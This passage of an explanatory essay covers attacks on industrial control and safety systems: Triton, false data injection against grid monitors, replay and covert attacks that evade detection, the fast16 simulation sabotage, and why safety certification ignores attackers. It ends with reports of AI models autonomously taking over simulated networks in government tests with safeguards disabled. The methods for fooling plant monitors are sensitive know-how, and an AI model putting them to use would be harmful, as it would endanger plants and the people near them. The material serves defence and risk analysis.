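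FireEye had high confidence in the link but acknowledged that it had no specific evidence that the institute had written Triton itself. It inferred this from the institute's expertise. It also could not rule out that employees had acted without approval, though it thought this less plausible.

Analysts first suspected a state partly because Triton seemed expensive to develop. That argument is weak, since Di Pinto and colleagues reproduced much of the work and concluded that it did not require a state's resources. The case against the institute rests on the links that FireEye found and on whatever evidence governments hold.

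The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the institute in October 2020. A US grand jury indicted one of its employees, the programmer Evgeny Gladkikh, in June 2021, and the Justice Department made the charges public in March 2022. The charges are conspiracy to damage an energy facility, an attempt to damage one, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The first two each carry up to 20 years in prison. E&E News reports that the State Department offered $10 million for information on him. The Justice Department notes that an indictment is only an allegation, and that Gladkikh's department at the institute had publicly described its work on threats to critical infrastructure as research.

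The indictment does not name the refinery. Hart Energy reports that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia, which is consistent with the earlier identification of Petro Rabigh.

The group remained active after its discovery. Between February and July 2018, according to the Justice Department, the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. In April 2019, CERT-EU's *New TRITON attack* reported victims in the Middle East and North America. By then, FireEye had found the group at a second facility. Carcano told SecurityWeek that Triton did not appear to have been used there, so the intrusion is not evidence that the group had attacked another safety system.

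Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018. In March 2022, the FBI warned that older versions remained in use, that the institute was still targeting energy companies, and that attackers could design a similar attack against other manufacturers' safety systems.

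## False readings and false calculations that look normal

Triton let attackers change what a safety controller would do. Attackers can also falsify the readings that controllers and staff rely on, as Stuxnet did when it played a 21-second recording to the control room at Natanz. Control engineers have worked out mathematically which false readings a monitoring system can detect.

### A check on three meters

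Two pipes supply all the flow in a third, and each of the three has a flow meter. The meters read 10, 20 and 30 litres a second. A monitor can add the first two readings and compare the sum with the third. If the first meter sticks at 15, the sum is 35 but the third meter still reads 30, so the monitor raises an alarm.

The alarm doesn't show which meter is faulty. If the meters read 15, 20 and 30, the wrong reading could be the first (with a true flow of 10), the second (15) or the third (35).

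An attacker who can alter two meters can avoid the alarm. Readings of 15, 20 and 35 pass because the first two add up to the third, even though the first and third are false. An attacker can easily shift both meters by the same amount at the same moment, which would seldom happen by chance.

Suppose the plant protects the third meter so that nobody can falsify it. The attacker can still raise the first reading to 15 and lower the second to 15, because the two still add up to 30 and pass the check. If the plant also protects the first meter, the trustworthy readings of 10 and 30 mean that the second must read 20, and the plant can detect any other value as false. Protecting any two of the three meters is enough, because any two readings determine all three flows. In a larger network, the plant has to choose protected meters whose readings together determine all the other flows. Two meters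 on the same pipe would not do this, because the second would only repeat the first.

### False data in a power grid

A grid's control centre runs a similar check on a much larger scale. It cannot measure every quantity it needs, so it calculates the grid's most likely condition from the meter readings it has, a process called state estimation. Operators use the result to decide, for example, whether to raise a generator's output in case another fails.

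Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, studied this check in a simplified, linear model of a grid:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of *m* meter readings, and *x* is the list of *n* unknown quantities describing the grid's condition. *H* is a table of numbers that depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines, and *e* stands for small meter errors. In the pipe example, *x* consists of the two incoming flows, 10 and 20. *H* specifies that the first meter measures the first flow, the second measures the second flow, and the third measures their sum.

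The control centre finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings, *z*. It then calculates what the meters should show if that estimate were right, *Hx̂*, and measures the gap, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the centre concludes that at least one reading is bad. Engineers set the threshold by assuming that meter errors are independent and follow a bell curve, which lets them calculate how often ordinary meter errors would cause a false alarm.

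Now suppose an attacker picks any list of errors *c* and adds *Hc* to the readings. The estimate changes from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the new gap is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The two additions cancel, so the attack doesn't change the gap. With *c* = (5, 0), the attacker adds 5, 0 and 5 to the three pipe meters, which then read 15, 20 and 35. With *c* = (5, −5), the attacker adds 5, −5 and 0, and the meters read 15, 15 and 30.

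A stricter threshold would not help, because the attack leaves the gap unchanged however large *c* is. Power engineers had already developed methods for detecting several bad readings that mask one another, but Liu and colleagues point out that these methods all start from the same gap, so the false data gets past them too.

In a longer version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved that an attacker who can alter more than *m* − *n* meters can always construct such an attack, whichever meters those are. In the pipe example *m* − *n* is 1, so any two meters are enough. An attack on a real grid can need far fewer than *m* − *n* meters, because each meter's reading depends on only a few nearby quantities. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect) and 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually put a chosen error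 into one chosen quantity by altering 10 meters. When the researchers allowed only four altered meters and accepted any error, an ordinary PC found a suitable combination in about a tenth of a second.

These attacks are harder to carry out on a real grid. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only at the control centre. They also have to alter meters in guarded substations or intercept the readings in transit. Liu and colleagues add that experienced operators might notice something odd, and that the linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids. Learning the layout is less of an obstacle for intruders like those in Ukraine in 2015, who spent months in the networks of the companies they attacked.

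The attack does not depend on the linear model. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) uses the full, nonlinear relation between a grid's condition and its meter readings, and defines false readings as unobservable if they match what the meters would show in some other condition of the grid. However, the paper argues that such readings can seldom cause physical damage. Most large grids follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after losing any one component. This leaves spare capacity, so a moderate mistake by an operator acting on false data won't necessarily overload a line.

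### How many measurements to protect

In the pipe example, two protected meters were enough because there were two unknown flows. More generally, *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, a response to the 2009 paper, proves that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. A basic set has as many meters as there are unknown quantities, and their readings alone determine those quantities. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) explains that the control centre can then check the estimate from all the meters against the estimate from the protected ones.

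For a grid with *N* buses, *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) puts the number of meters that need protection at *N* − 1. The 300-bus test grid would need 299 protected meters, a little over a quarter of its 1,122. Adding meters does not lower this number, because an attacker can falsify those too.

Locking a meter's cabinet is not enough to protect its reading. The meter's calibration, the cable and the computers along the way must all be trustworthy for the reading to reach the control centre unaltered. At Natanz, if Langner is right, Stuxnet falsified the calibration of pressure sensors that nobody had physically touched.

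Several hundred such upgrades can exceed a grid company's budget, and even a company that can afford them needs years to install them. The 2016 paper warns that upgrading meters in a random order could leave many quantities exposed for most of that time. It recommends starting with the meters that secure the most important quantities. The 2018 paper considers a different compromise, protecting just enough meters to force an attacker to alter at least a chosen number of the others. Both methods increase the work an attacker has to do, but undetectable attacks remain possible.

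### Replayed readings

The checks so far compare readings taken at the same moment. A monitor can also check whether readings change over time as expected. If a controller opens a drain valve, for example, the level in the tank should fall.

A replay can defeat this check too. *TRUST Security Seminar*, a talk abstract by Bruno Sinopoli, describes an attacker who waits until the plant is running steadily, records its sensor readings, and then replays them while interfering with the process. Sinopoli compares this to intruders who play old footage on a security camera's monitor. The attacker doesn't need to know how the plant works, only that its readings normally stay much the same.

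Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed a common type of controller that predicts each reading and raises an alarm when its predictions are too far off for too long. They found that when an attacker replays old readings to many such controllers, the alarm soon sounds no more often than it does by mistake in normal operation. The exceptions are controllers whose internal calculations become unstable when they receive the old readings.

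Suppose random disturbances change the level in a tank each minute by an amount with a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely values scatter). The controller reads the error and corrects it, so it always expects the next reading to be on target. The difference between the expected and actual readings therefore also has a variance of 1. A replayed recording from an earlier hour contains the same kind of differences, so it looks normal whatever the real level is.

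### Secret test signals

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy is to add a small, secret random amount to every command. Later papers call this dynamic watermarking. Live readings show the plant's response to the current random amounts, while a recording shows its response to old ones.

In the tank example, suppose the secret amounts have a variance of 0.25. The controller accounts for each amount, so in normal operation the difference between expected and actual readings still has a variance of 1. During a replay, the recorded level reflects an old secret amount and does not respond to the new one. Each of these two mismatches adds 0.25, raising the variance of the difference to 1.5.

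Even when there is no attack, the secret signal raises the variance of the level from 1 to 1.25. Detection is also slow, because a monitor that checks only the variance needs about 130 readings, or more than two hours at one a minute, to keep both false alarms and missed attacks down to five per cent. A secret signal four times as strong would raise the variance during a replay to 3 and reveal the attack much sooner, but it would also double the normal variation in the level. That may be acceptable for a tank but not for a process that runs close to a dangerous limit.

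*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes the engineer's task as choosing the random signal to add to the control input that gives the best chance of detecting an attack without exceeding a set loss of control quality. In the standard theory, adding a random signal doesn't change the best controller, so the loss is easy to calculate. The paper takes a first step towards the same calculation for risk-sensitive controllers, which give more weight to large errors.

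Much of the original theory assumed linear plants with a few numerical sensors. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends it to nonlinear plants and gives engineers a way to weigh detection against lost performance. They can add the secret signal to an existing controller without redesigning the controller or the detector. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) applies the method to controllers that work from camera images. Equations for how every pixel should change are hard to write, so the system learns from data how the scene responds to commands. It then checks whether new images reflect the secret signal in the latest command.

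A secret signal works only if the attacker can't read it or switch off the check. At Natanz, Stuxnet ran on the controller that issued the commands, so it could have read any secret signal the controller generated and tampered with any check the controller performed. The check would have needed separate equipment with its own connection to the sensors.

### Attacks that no monitor can detect

A secret signal also fails against an attacker who understands the plant well enough. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a general condition for an attack on a linear plant to be undetectable:

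*y*(*x*₁, *u*, *t*) = *y*(*x*₂, 0, *t*)

*y* stands for the sensor readings at time *t*, *u* for the attack, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ for two possible starting conditions of the plant. The left side gives the readings when the plant starts in *x*₁ and is attacked, and the right side gives the readings when it starts in *x*₂ and is not attacked. If the two sides match at every moment, a plant that is not under attack could have produced the same readings, so no analysis of them can reveal the attack.

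The condition is harder to meet when a monitor follows the plant over time. Pasqualetti and colleagues would call the pipe check a static monitor, meaning one that treats each set of readings separately. It cannot detect any attack on the process itself. If an intruder opens a valve and the flows really become 15, 20 and 35, the readings are accurate and the sum is correct. A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how the plant changes, so the attacker has to keep the readings consistent with the plant's physics at every instant. It may outperform a static monitor even with fewer sensors.

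Identifying which sensors an attacker has altered is harder than detecting the attack. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that if an attacker could alter two points without being detected, then a monitor can detect but not locate some attack on a single point. With the pipe meters, for example, false readings on two meters can pass the check, so a false reading on one of them sets off an alarm without showing which meter is wrong.

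The researchers then consider a monitor that injects a secret signal. They prove that the signal does not change whether undetectable attacks exist, and that an attacker can design one without knowing the signal. In a linear plant, the effects of the attack and the secret signal add together, so an attacker who raises the tank's level by 5 can subtract 5 from every reading. This removes only the effect of the attack, so the readings still show the plant's response to the secret signal. Engineers call this a covert attack. A replay is easier to catch because it discards the real readings, including the plant's response to the signal.

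An attack that is undetectable without random sensor noise stays undetectable with it, and noise can also help the attacker hide. In simulations, the researchers designed undetectable attacks that destabilised a small power grid and stole water from a reservoir in a model of a city's supply.

These proofs assume an attacker who knows the plant's equations exactly, knows its full condition at every moment and has unlimited computing power. Real attackers know less. A covert attacker with a slightly wrong model will subtract slightly wrong amounts, and the errors may build up until they show. The proof about secret signals covers only those added to the plant's inputs and readings, so a defender can still make the attacker's model out of date by secretly changing how the plant itself responds. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues argue for active methods in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent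 Attacks in Control Systems* because passive monitoring can fail against attackers who know the model and have access to some of the plant's inputs and outputs.

Work since 2025 has made the limits more general. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) treats covert attacks, replays and attacks that exploit plant motions the sensors don't register as forms of a single kind of attack. Its conditions for an undetectable attack depend on the plant, the commands the monitor sent and the readings that came back, not on the detection method. A better algorithm therefore cannot find an attack that meets these conditions, though a sensor the attacker can't reach might. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) reviews research that measures how exposed a plant is to stealthy attacks. Operators who can't rule out such attacks can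 at least use these measures to compare designs.

### Fast16 and the falsified simulations

Attackers can also falsify the calculations that engineers use to judge a design. *fast16* (April 2026), by the US security firm SentinelOne, describes malware from about 2005 that altered the output of engineering software. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two of the target programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes, the behaviour of materials and explosions. The malware interfered only with simulations of high-explosive detonations, and Symantec concludes that it was almost certainly meant to sabotage nuclear weapons research.

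Fast16 loaded when the computer started. Whenever the computer read a program from disk, fast16 used a list of 101 rules to check it for instruction sequences typical of the simulation programs it targeted. If it found them, it changed the program's code in memory and inserted its own calculation. The simulation then ran as usual, but some of its results were false.

An engineer who doubted a result could run the same simulation on another computer. SentinelOne points out that a separate system would have exposed the sabotage, but that fast16 got around this by copying itself to other Windows computers on the local network, so that they would produce the same wrong answer.

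The malware did not install itself on a computer if it detected any of 18 security products there, and Symantec found that its developers had built it to stay inside the target's network. It could therefore spread widely among the engineers' own machines with little risk of being discovered elsewhere, as Stuxnet was.

How the engineers interpreted the results is less clear. The code contained separate rules for up to ten versions of the simulation software. In at least one case, the developers had added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that users may have gone back to the older version when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers then targeted that version too. Zero Day infers that the attackers may have received regular intelligence about which version the engineers were using. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on the order of the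 rules in a single recovered sample.

Analysts also disagree about the likely harm. SentinelOne, which had not identified the simulations at the time, thought small systematic errors could slow research, degrade engineered systems or even contribute to a catastrophe. The physicist David Albright, who examined fast16's effect on nuclear work, told Zero Day he highly doubted the false results had reached real devices. He expected the engineers to notice repeated failures and waste time and resources on a problem that did not exist. Symantec thinks the results may have looked reasonable to a casual reader but inconsistent to an expert, because fast16 changed some values without changing others that depended on them.

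No one has publicly identified a victim. The best evidence that someone used fast16 is that it appears in a leaked list of software that the US National Security Agency (NSA) gave its operators so that they would not interfere with friendly operations. In the entry for fast16, the NSA told them there was nothing to see. Albright considers Iran the likely target because of the timing and the focus on uranium, though he does not exclude North Korea or Syria. According to Zero Day, the United States, Israel or an ally probably created it, but the evidence is also indirect.

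### Whether fast16 came before Stuxnet

SentinelOne writes that fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years and was the first operation of its kind. Symantec puts the gap at about two years, and Zero Day argues that fast16 and Stuxnet were contemporary.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as the start of Stuxnet. Fast16's main program has a build date of 30 August 2005. Stuxnet's developers registered internet addresses for it in November 2005, tested the sabotage in the United States in early 2006, and had it installed in Iran in 2007. Fast16 was therefore finished before Stuxnet was in use, but people were already working on Stuxnet at the time. The gap is about five years only if measured to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Zero Day's account fits the known dates best, and on that account the two programs look like parts of one campaign to slow Iran's nuclear work.

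### Attacks on the model behind a design

Engineers often rely on simulations because physical tests would be too slow, costly or dangerous, for example to show that a pressure vessel will hold or that a plant stays safe in each of its permitted settings. A safety argument based on a simulation depends on the computer running the calculation the engineers specified. Fast16 altered the calculation without changing the equipment or the design.

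Repeating a calculation on a second computer, like installing a spare controller, protects against random faults but not against an attacker who has altered both machines. To detect such an attack, the second check has to be one that the same attack would not also corrupt. Engineers could run different software on a computer that has never been on the same network, work through a simplified case by hand, or test a physical sample.

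Fast16's likely targets may have had few of these options. Albright believes that by 2005 Iran's weapons research continued only on a reduced scale and through computer simulation, so the engineers would have had no new physical tests to compare with the simulated results.

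## Why failure rates for natural faults do not cover attackers

Adding a second, identical channel to a safety instrumented system (SIS) greatly improves the failure figure that engineers calculate when they certify the system, but it adds little protection against an attacker who can alter both channels. Similarly, a second computer on the same network did little to protect against fast16.

### How engineers certify a shutdown system

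IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it for refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. Under both, engineers list the plant's hazards and estimate how often each would cause an accident if there were no SIS. If that rate is higher than the owner or regulator will tolerate, the SIS has to reduce it to a tolerable level.

The standards define four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that seldom has to act, the level depends on its average probability of failure on demand. A demand is any event that requires the SIS to act, such as a pressure exceeding its limit.

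| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers calculate this probability from the failure rates of the hardware. They must also show that the system has enough redundancy for its level, and that they used approved methods to specify, program and test it. These methods are meant to prevent systematic failures, such as those caused by programming errors. These failures recur whenever the same conditions do. Engineers don't have to assign a rate to them, so the calculation covers only random hardware faults.

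### A worked example

Suppose the pressure in a vessel passes its limit once every ten years, and the vessel bursts each time unless the SIS acts. The owner will tolerate one burst in 10,000 years. The SIS may therefore fail on at most one demand in 1,000, which requires SIL 3.

The simplest design has a single channel with a sensor, a controller and a shut-off valve. Some faults set off an alarm and get repaired quickly. The calculation concerns dangerous undetected faults, such as a valve stuck open, which stay hidden until someone tests the system. Suppose these occur at a rate *λ* of 2 per million hours, and staff test the channel once a year, so the test interval *T* is 8,760 hours.

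Just after a test, the probability of a hidden fault is close to zero. It rises steadily to about *λT*, or 0.0175, just before the next test. The average over the year is half of that:

*λT*/2 = 0.0088

This is only SIL 2. With a demand every ten years, the vessel would burst about once in 1,100 years.

The engineers therefore add a second channel that can also shut the plant down by itself. The plant now loses its protection only if both channels have failed. Some causes can disable both at once, for example a calibration error that a technician repeats on both sensors. Engineers call the share of faults with such a common cause *β*, and IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating it. If *β* is 5 per cent, the average probability of failure on demand is approximately

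((1 − *β*)*λT*)²/3 + *βλT*/2 = 0.00009 + 0.00044 = 0.00053

The first term is the chance that both channels have failed for separate reasons. It is divided by 3 because both probabilities rise together between tests, and the average of *t*² over the interval is *T*²/3. The second term is the chance of a shared failure. Shared causes account for one fault in twenty but more than 80 per cent of the result.

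The system now meets SIL 3. Multiplying its probability of failure on demand, 0.00053, by a demand rate of one every ten years gives an accident rate of about 5 in 100,000 per year, or about one burst every 19,000 years.

The calculation gives a reasonable estimate of the risk from random faults, because manufacturers can pool records from thousands of similar valves, and corrosion will make valves stick at much the same rate next year. But it assumes closure, since it leaves out anyone who might disable the channels on purpose.

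### Adding an attacker

An intruder who reaches the engineering workstation that programs both channels can load a program into each that ignores high pressure, then use the ordinary controls to raise the pressure. The certified rate was low because it was the product of two small numbers, the chance of a demand in a given year and the chance that both channels would have failed by then. In a successful attack, the intruder causes both, so the accident rate from attacks equals the rate of successful attacks.

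If one such attack succeeds every 1,000 years, the total accident rate is 0.00105 per year, about twenty times the certified rate of 0.00005. The table shows the result for other rates.

| Successful attacks | Total accidents per year | Multiple of the certified rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00005 | 1 |
| One in 100,000 years | 0.00006 | 1.2 |
| One in 10,000 years | 0.00015 | 2.9 |
| One in 1,000 years | 0.00105 | 20 |

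If one attack succeeds every 1,000 years, using channels that never failed by themselves would reduce the total failure rate by only 5 per cent. Attacks would add less than a tenth to the certified failure rate only if they succeeded less than once in about 190,000 years.

An attacker who only disabled the channels, as the intruders at the Saudi refinery may have intended, would add much less risk than one who also caused the demand. If the yearly test uncovered the tampering, the plant would be unprotected for an average of six months after each attack. With one attack every 1,000 years and one natural demand every ten years, this would add 5 accidents per 100,000 years, doubling the certified rate.

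Triple redundancy like the refinery's doesn't change these results if all the processors accept the same harmful program. Using different equipment in each channel would help more, because the attacker would need a working method for each.

### Averages and worst cases

The failure calculation is an average. If a plant can fail in several ways, and way *i* has probability *pᵢ* and causes harm *L*(*i*, *d*) when the plant has defences *d*, the expected harm from random faults is

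Σ *pᵢ* *L*(*i*, *d*)

An adversary who knows the defences and can use any of these ways will pick the most harmful one:

max *L*(*i*, *d*), taken over all *i*

The second expression does not include the probabilities *pᵢ*, so a failure that almost never happens by chance counts as much as a common one if an attacker can cause it.

The best defence against attack can also differ from the best defence against wear. Suppose wear causes 95 per cent of a plant's leaks at valve A and 5 per cent at valve B, and the owner can guard only one valve at a time. Guarding A prevents 95 per cent of natural leaks, but an attacker will go to B and succeed every time. If the owner switches the guard between the valves at random, an attacker who doesn't know where the guard is will succeed only half the time, but half of the natural leaks will go unprevented, compared with 5 per cent before. The owner can't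 decide from the natural failure rates how much protection against wear to give up for protection against attack.

Random faults also seldom strike many plants at once. If 100 plants had the certified rate in the example, there would be an accident at one of them about once in 190 years, and two in the same week would be extremely unlikely. But an attacker with a method that works on one plant can use it on every plant with the same equipment on the same night, as intruders did at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025.

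Assuming the worst in every case would be too pessimistic, because no attacker can do everything. A more realistic calculation takes the maximum only over attacks that someone has the means and motive to carry out, so the result depends on the resources attacks require.

### Criticisms of the standard approach

In *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory*, Young and Leveson (2014) object to treating accidents as chains of component failures. A plant can have an accident even when every component works as designed, if the components receive the wrong commands or act at the wrong time. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine fits this description, since the breakers opened correctly when they received a valid command.

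One proposed method starts from the losses that the owner cannot accept and works back to the control actions that could cause them. For each action, engineers ask what would happen if the system failed to take it, took it when it shouldn't, took it too early or too late, or stopped too soon. They then look for ways each of these errors could happen, by accident or on purpose. At Natanz, such an analysis could have shown that closing the isolation valves on several stages while the exhaust valves stayed shut was dangerous, without anyone having to predict Stuxnet.

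The method finds dangerous conditions that a failure-rate calculation would miss. But it produces no probabilities, so an owner with a limited budget still has to decide which ones to deal with first.

*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) keeps the usual structure of a safety case, the document in which a company argues from evidence that its system is safe, and examines how security affects each part of the argument. Evidence of a component's reliability, for example, is weaker if someone could have tampered with the component before delivery. The paper also points out that security controls become less effective over a system's life as attackers become more capable. A plant may therefore have to replace equipment that still works, which a schedule based on wear would not predict.

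Many organisations score the risk of deliberate attack by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, Cox (2008) argues that this gives misleading results when the three factors depend on one another. Attackers prefer vulnerable targets, so threat and vulnerability tend to rise together.

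Multiplying the average number of attacks by the average vulnerability underestimates successful attacks when attackers choose the more vulnerable plant. In a simple example, attacks would succeed 90 per cent of the time at plant A and 10 per cent of the time at plant B, and an attacker makes one attack a year, always on A. The plants average half an attack a year and a vulnerability of 50 per cent, which predicts 0.25 successful attacks per plant each year. The true average is 0.45, because A can expect 0.9 successful attacks a year and B none.

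The formula also overstates the benefit of defences. If plant A reduces its vulnerability to 5 per cent, the formula predicts 0.05 successful attacks a year, because it assumes the attacker will keep choosing A. But the attacker will switch to B and succeed 0.1 times a year, twice as often as predicted. Cox recommends replacing the fixed probability of attack with a model of how attackers choose targets in response to defences. Such a model requires assumptions about what attackers want and know, which can also be wrong, but it makes them explicit.

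### What the safety standards require on security

The first edition of IEC 61508, from 1998, excluded precautions against unauthorised people who might damage a safety system. The 2010 edition requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions when they identify hazards. If such an action is reasonably foreseeable, they should analyse the security threats and then the system's vulnerabilities.

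The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 went further and required a security risk assessment of the SIS. The assessment must describe the threats, including deliberate attacks on hardware and programs, along with their likelihood and possible consequences. It must also cover every phase from design to maintenance and determine what further protection the system needs. The designers must then make the system resilient against the identified risks.

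Engineers usually take the details of that protection from IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. The series defines four security levels by the kind of attacker a system should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 covers attackers with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control systems, and level 4 covers attackers with the same knowledge, extensive resources and strong motivation.

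A safety integrity level (SIL) and a security level measure different things. A system can have a very low rate of random failure and still be easy to reprogram. Neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 has engineers add an attack rate to the probability of failure on demand, so a SIL 3 figure means the same with or without a good security assessment. Keeping the well-supported failure rate separate from a poorly supported attack rate is sensible, as long as the people who rely on the SIL know that it leaves out attacks.

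### Can attack rates be estimated too?

A defender of the usual method could reply that attacks have rates too. Insurers price cover for burglary and computer crime even though burglars and hackers choose their victims. Some of the numbers for natural faults are also rough. In the worked example, more than 80 per cent of the result came from *β*, which engineers often estimate with a checklist. The defender could argue that it is inconsistent to accept that judgement but refuse to make one about attackers.

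This is a fair reply for common attacks with little targeting, such as ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports survey data in which the share of industrial organisations with at least one incident rose from 22 to 34 per cent in a year. An owner can use such figures to plan staffing and backups. But a rate that can rise by more than half in a year is a poor basis for a certificate meant to last decades.

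Destructive attacks on safety systems are too rare to count in this way. If none occurs in *N* plant-years, statisticians can still say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*N*. Ten thousand plants that each ran for ten years without an attack causing an accident would give an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 per year, lower than the certified rate in the example.

That would be reassuring if the plants were independent and the rate stayed constant. But one new attack method can make thousands of plants vulnerable on the same day, so 100,000 plant-years under the old conditions are weak evidence about the next year. The records may also be incomplete. When staff mistake an attack for a breakdown or a human error, as at the Saudi refinery and the Polish heat and power plant, it enters the failure statistics instead of the attack statistics.

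Langner also criticises the argument that the risk must be low if nobody can name a likely attacker with a motive. He considers it a gamble to base national security on theories about what adversaries want, and notes that no one can show that deterrence works on non-state groups. He admits that he can't explain why America's enemies had not yet attacked its infrastructure in this way.

Estimates of attack rates are still useful if engineers treat them as assumptions. For example, an owner can use the table of attack rates above to see how rare successful attacks must be for the certified figure to be roughly right. An owner who isn't confident that they are that rare has a reason to pay for protection, even without knowing the true rate.

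### What attacks cost

Stuxnet was expensive to develop. Langner argues that its developers must have tested it on a working copy of a Natanz cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges react quite differently to changes in pressure and speed. Criminals and terrorists could not build such a test plant. Langner also estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. Both are inferences from the code, since the developers have published no accounts.

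Other attackers can avoid most of these costs. Someone who wants the victim to know about the attack doesn't have to disguise it. Power stations, substations and chemical plants mostly use standard products from a handful of manufacturers, so an engineer who knows the system at one plant can apply that knowledge at others. Langner expected attackers to give up some sophistication and reliability in exchange for scale. A crude method used against hundreds of targets can do great harm even if it fails at half of them. Skilled people would also have to develop each method only once and could then package it as a tool for others.

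An attack on French supermarkets in October 2026 closely fits that prediction, which Langner made in 2013. Xinhua's *France : plusieurs centaines de supermarchés touchés par une cyberattaque* (2026), citing the broadcaster BFM TV, reports that attackers interfered with refrigeration controls at at least 300 Intermarché and Netto shops and nearly 100 Coopérative U shops on the night of 11 to 12 October. The controls, made by the Danish company Danfoss, normally run a defrosting cycle to remove ice. The attackers forced this cycle to run continuously with a target temperature of 50 °C. Shops had to destroy fresh and frozen food, and early estimates put the losses at up to several million euros.

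*Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, adds that the attack started some fires. It reports that more than 1,300 web control panels for such systems had been publicly accessible for months, and that 85 per cent of them ran outdated software with known flaws. More than half of the exposed panels worldwide were in France. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, found a vulnerability in Danfoss's software. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*, the agency ruled out a sophisticated attack and pointed to basic security failings.

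Nobody has published what the attack cost, but these findings suggest that it was cheap. The attackers didn't need a test plant or a way to cross an air gap, and they used a function that all of these systems have. As at Natanz, the attackers did damage by using a feature that handled an everyday problem.

*La France accuse l'Iran d'une cyberattaque contre les rayons réfrigérés des supermarchés* reports that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, confirmed that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had carried out the attack. If he is right, a state chose a simple method when it could have paid for a harder one. Owners therefore can't assume that states launch only expensive attacks or ignore small targets.

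A British case from the same year provides less evidence about cost. In July 2026 a cyberattack stopped a UK power plant for four days. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) quotes the energy minister Michael Shanks, who confirmed that an incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name it. The government said the country's energy system was never at risk, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Iran-linked Cyberattackers Shut Down a UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026). The claim of a link to Iran comes from unnamed sources cited by the Telegraph.

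The attackers' method is not public, so they may have used a stolen password or spent months preparing. The case still shows that attackers can stop a small generator for days. Around the same time, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water utilities in the United States. Dan Bird of the security firm Horizon3.ai told Zorz that organisations in critical supply chains must not assume they are too small to be targets.

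Equipment that anyone can reach over the internet is the easiest to attack, and there is more of it each year. *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026), which covers a report by the internet-scanning company Censys, notes that hacking campaigns and published warnings have done little to change this.

### AI models on simulated networks

AI models can now do some of the work that made attacks expensive. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this by having advanced models try to take over simulated networks, called cyber ranges, without human help.

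One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, became the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial controls. AISI cautioned that this didn't prove the model was bad at attacking such controls, because it got stuck in the ordinary computers before reaching them.

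A newer version of the same model soon completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

On both ranges, the model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. The results are therefore better evidence of what an intruder could do in a poorly monitored plant than in one whose staff are watching.

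AISI then built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, simulates a corporate network with stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on 1 December 2026 that these two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. AISI had disabled the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with attacks, so the public would not get the same results from the released versions.

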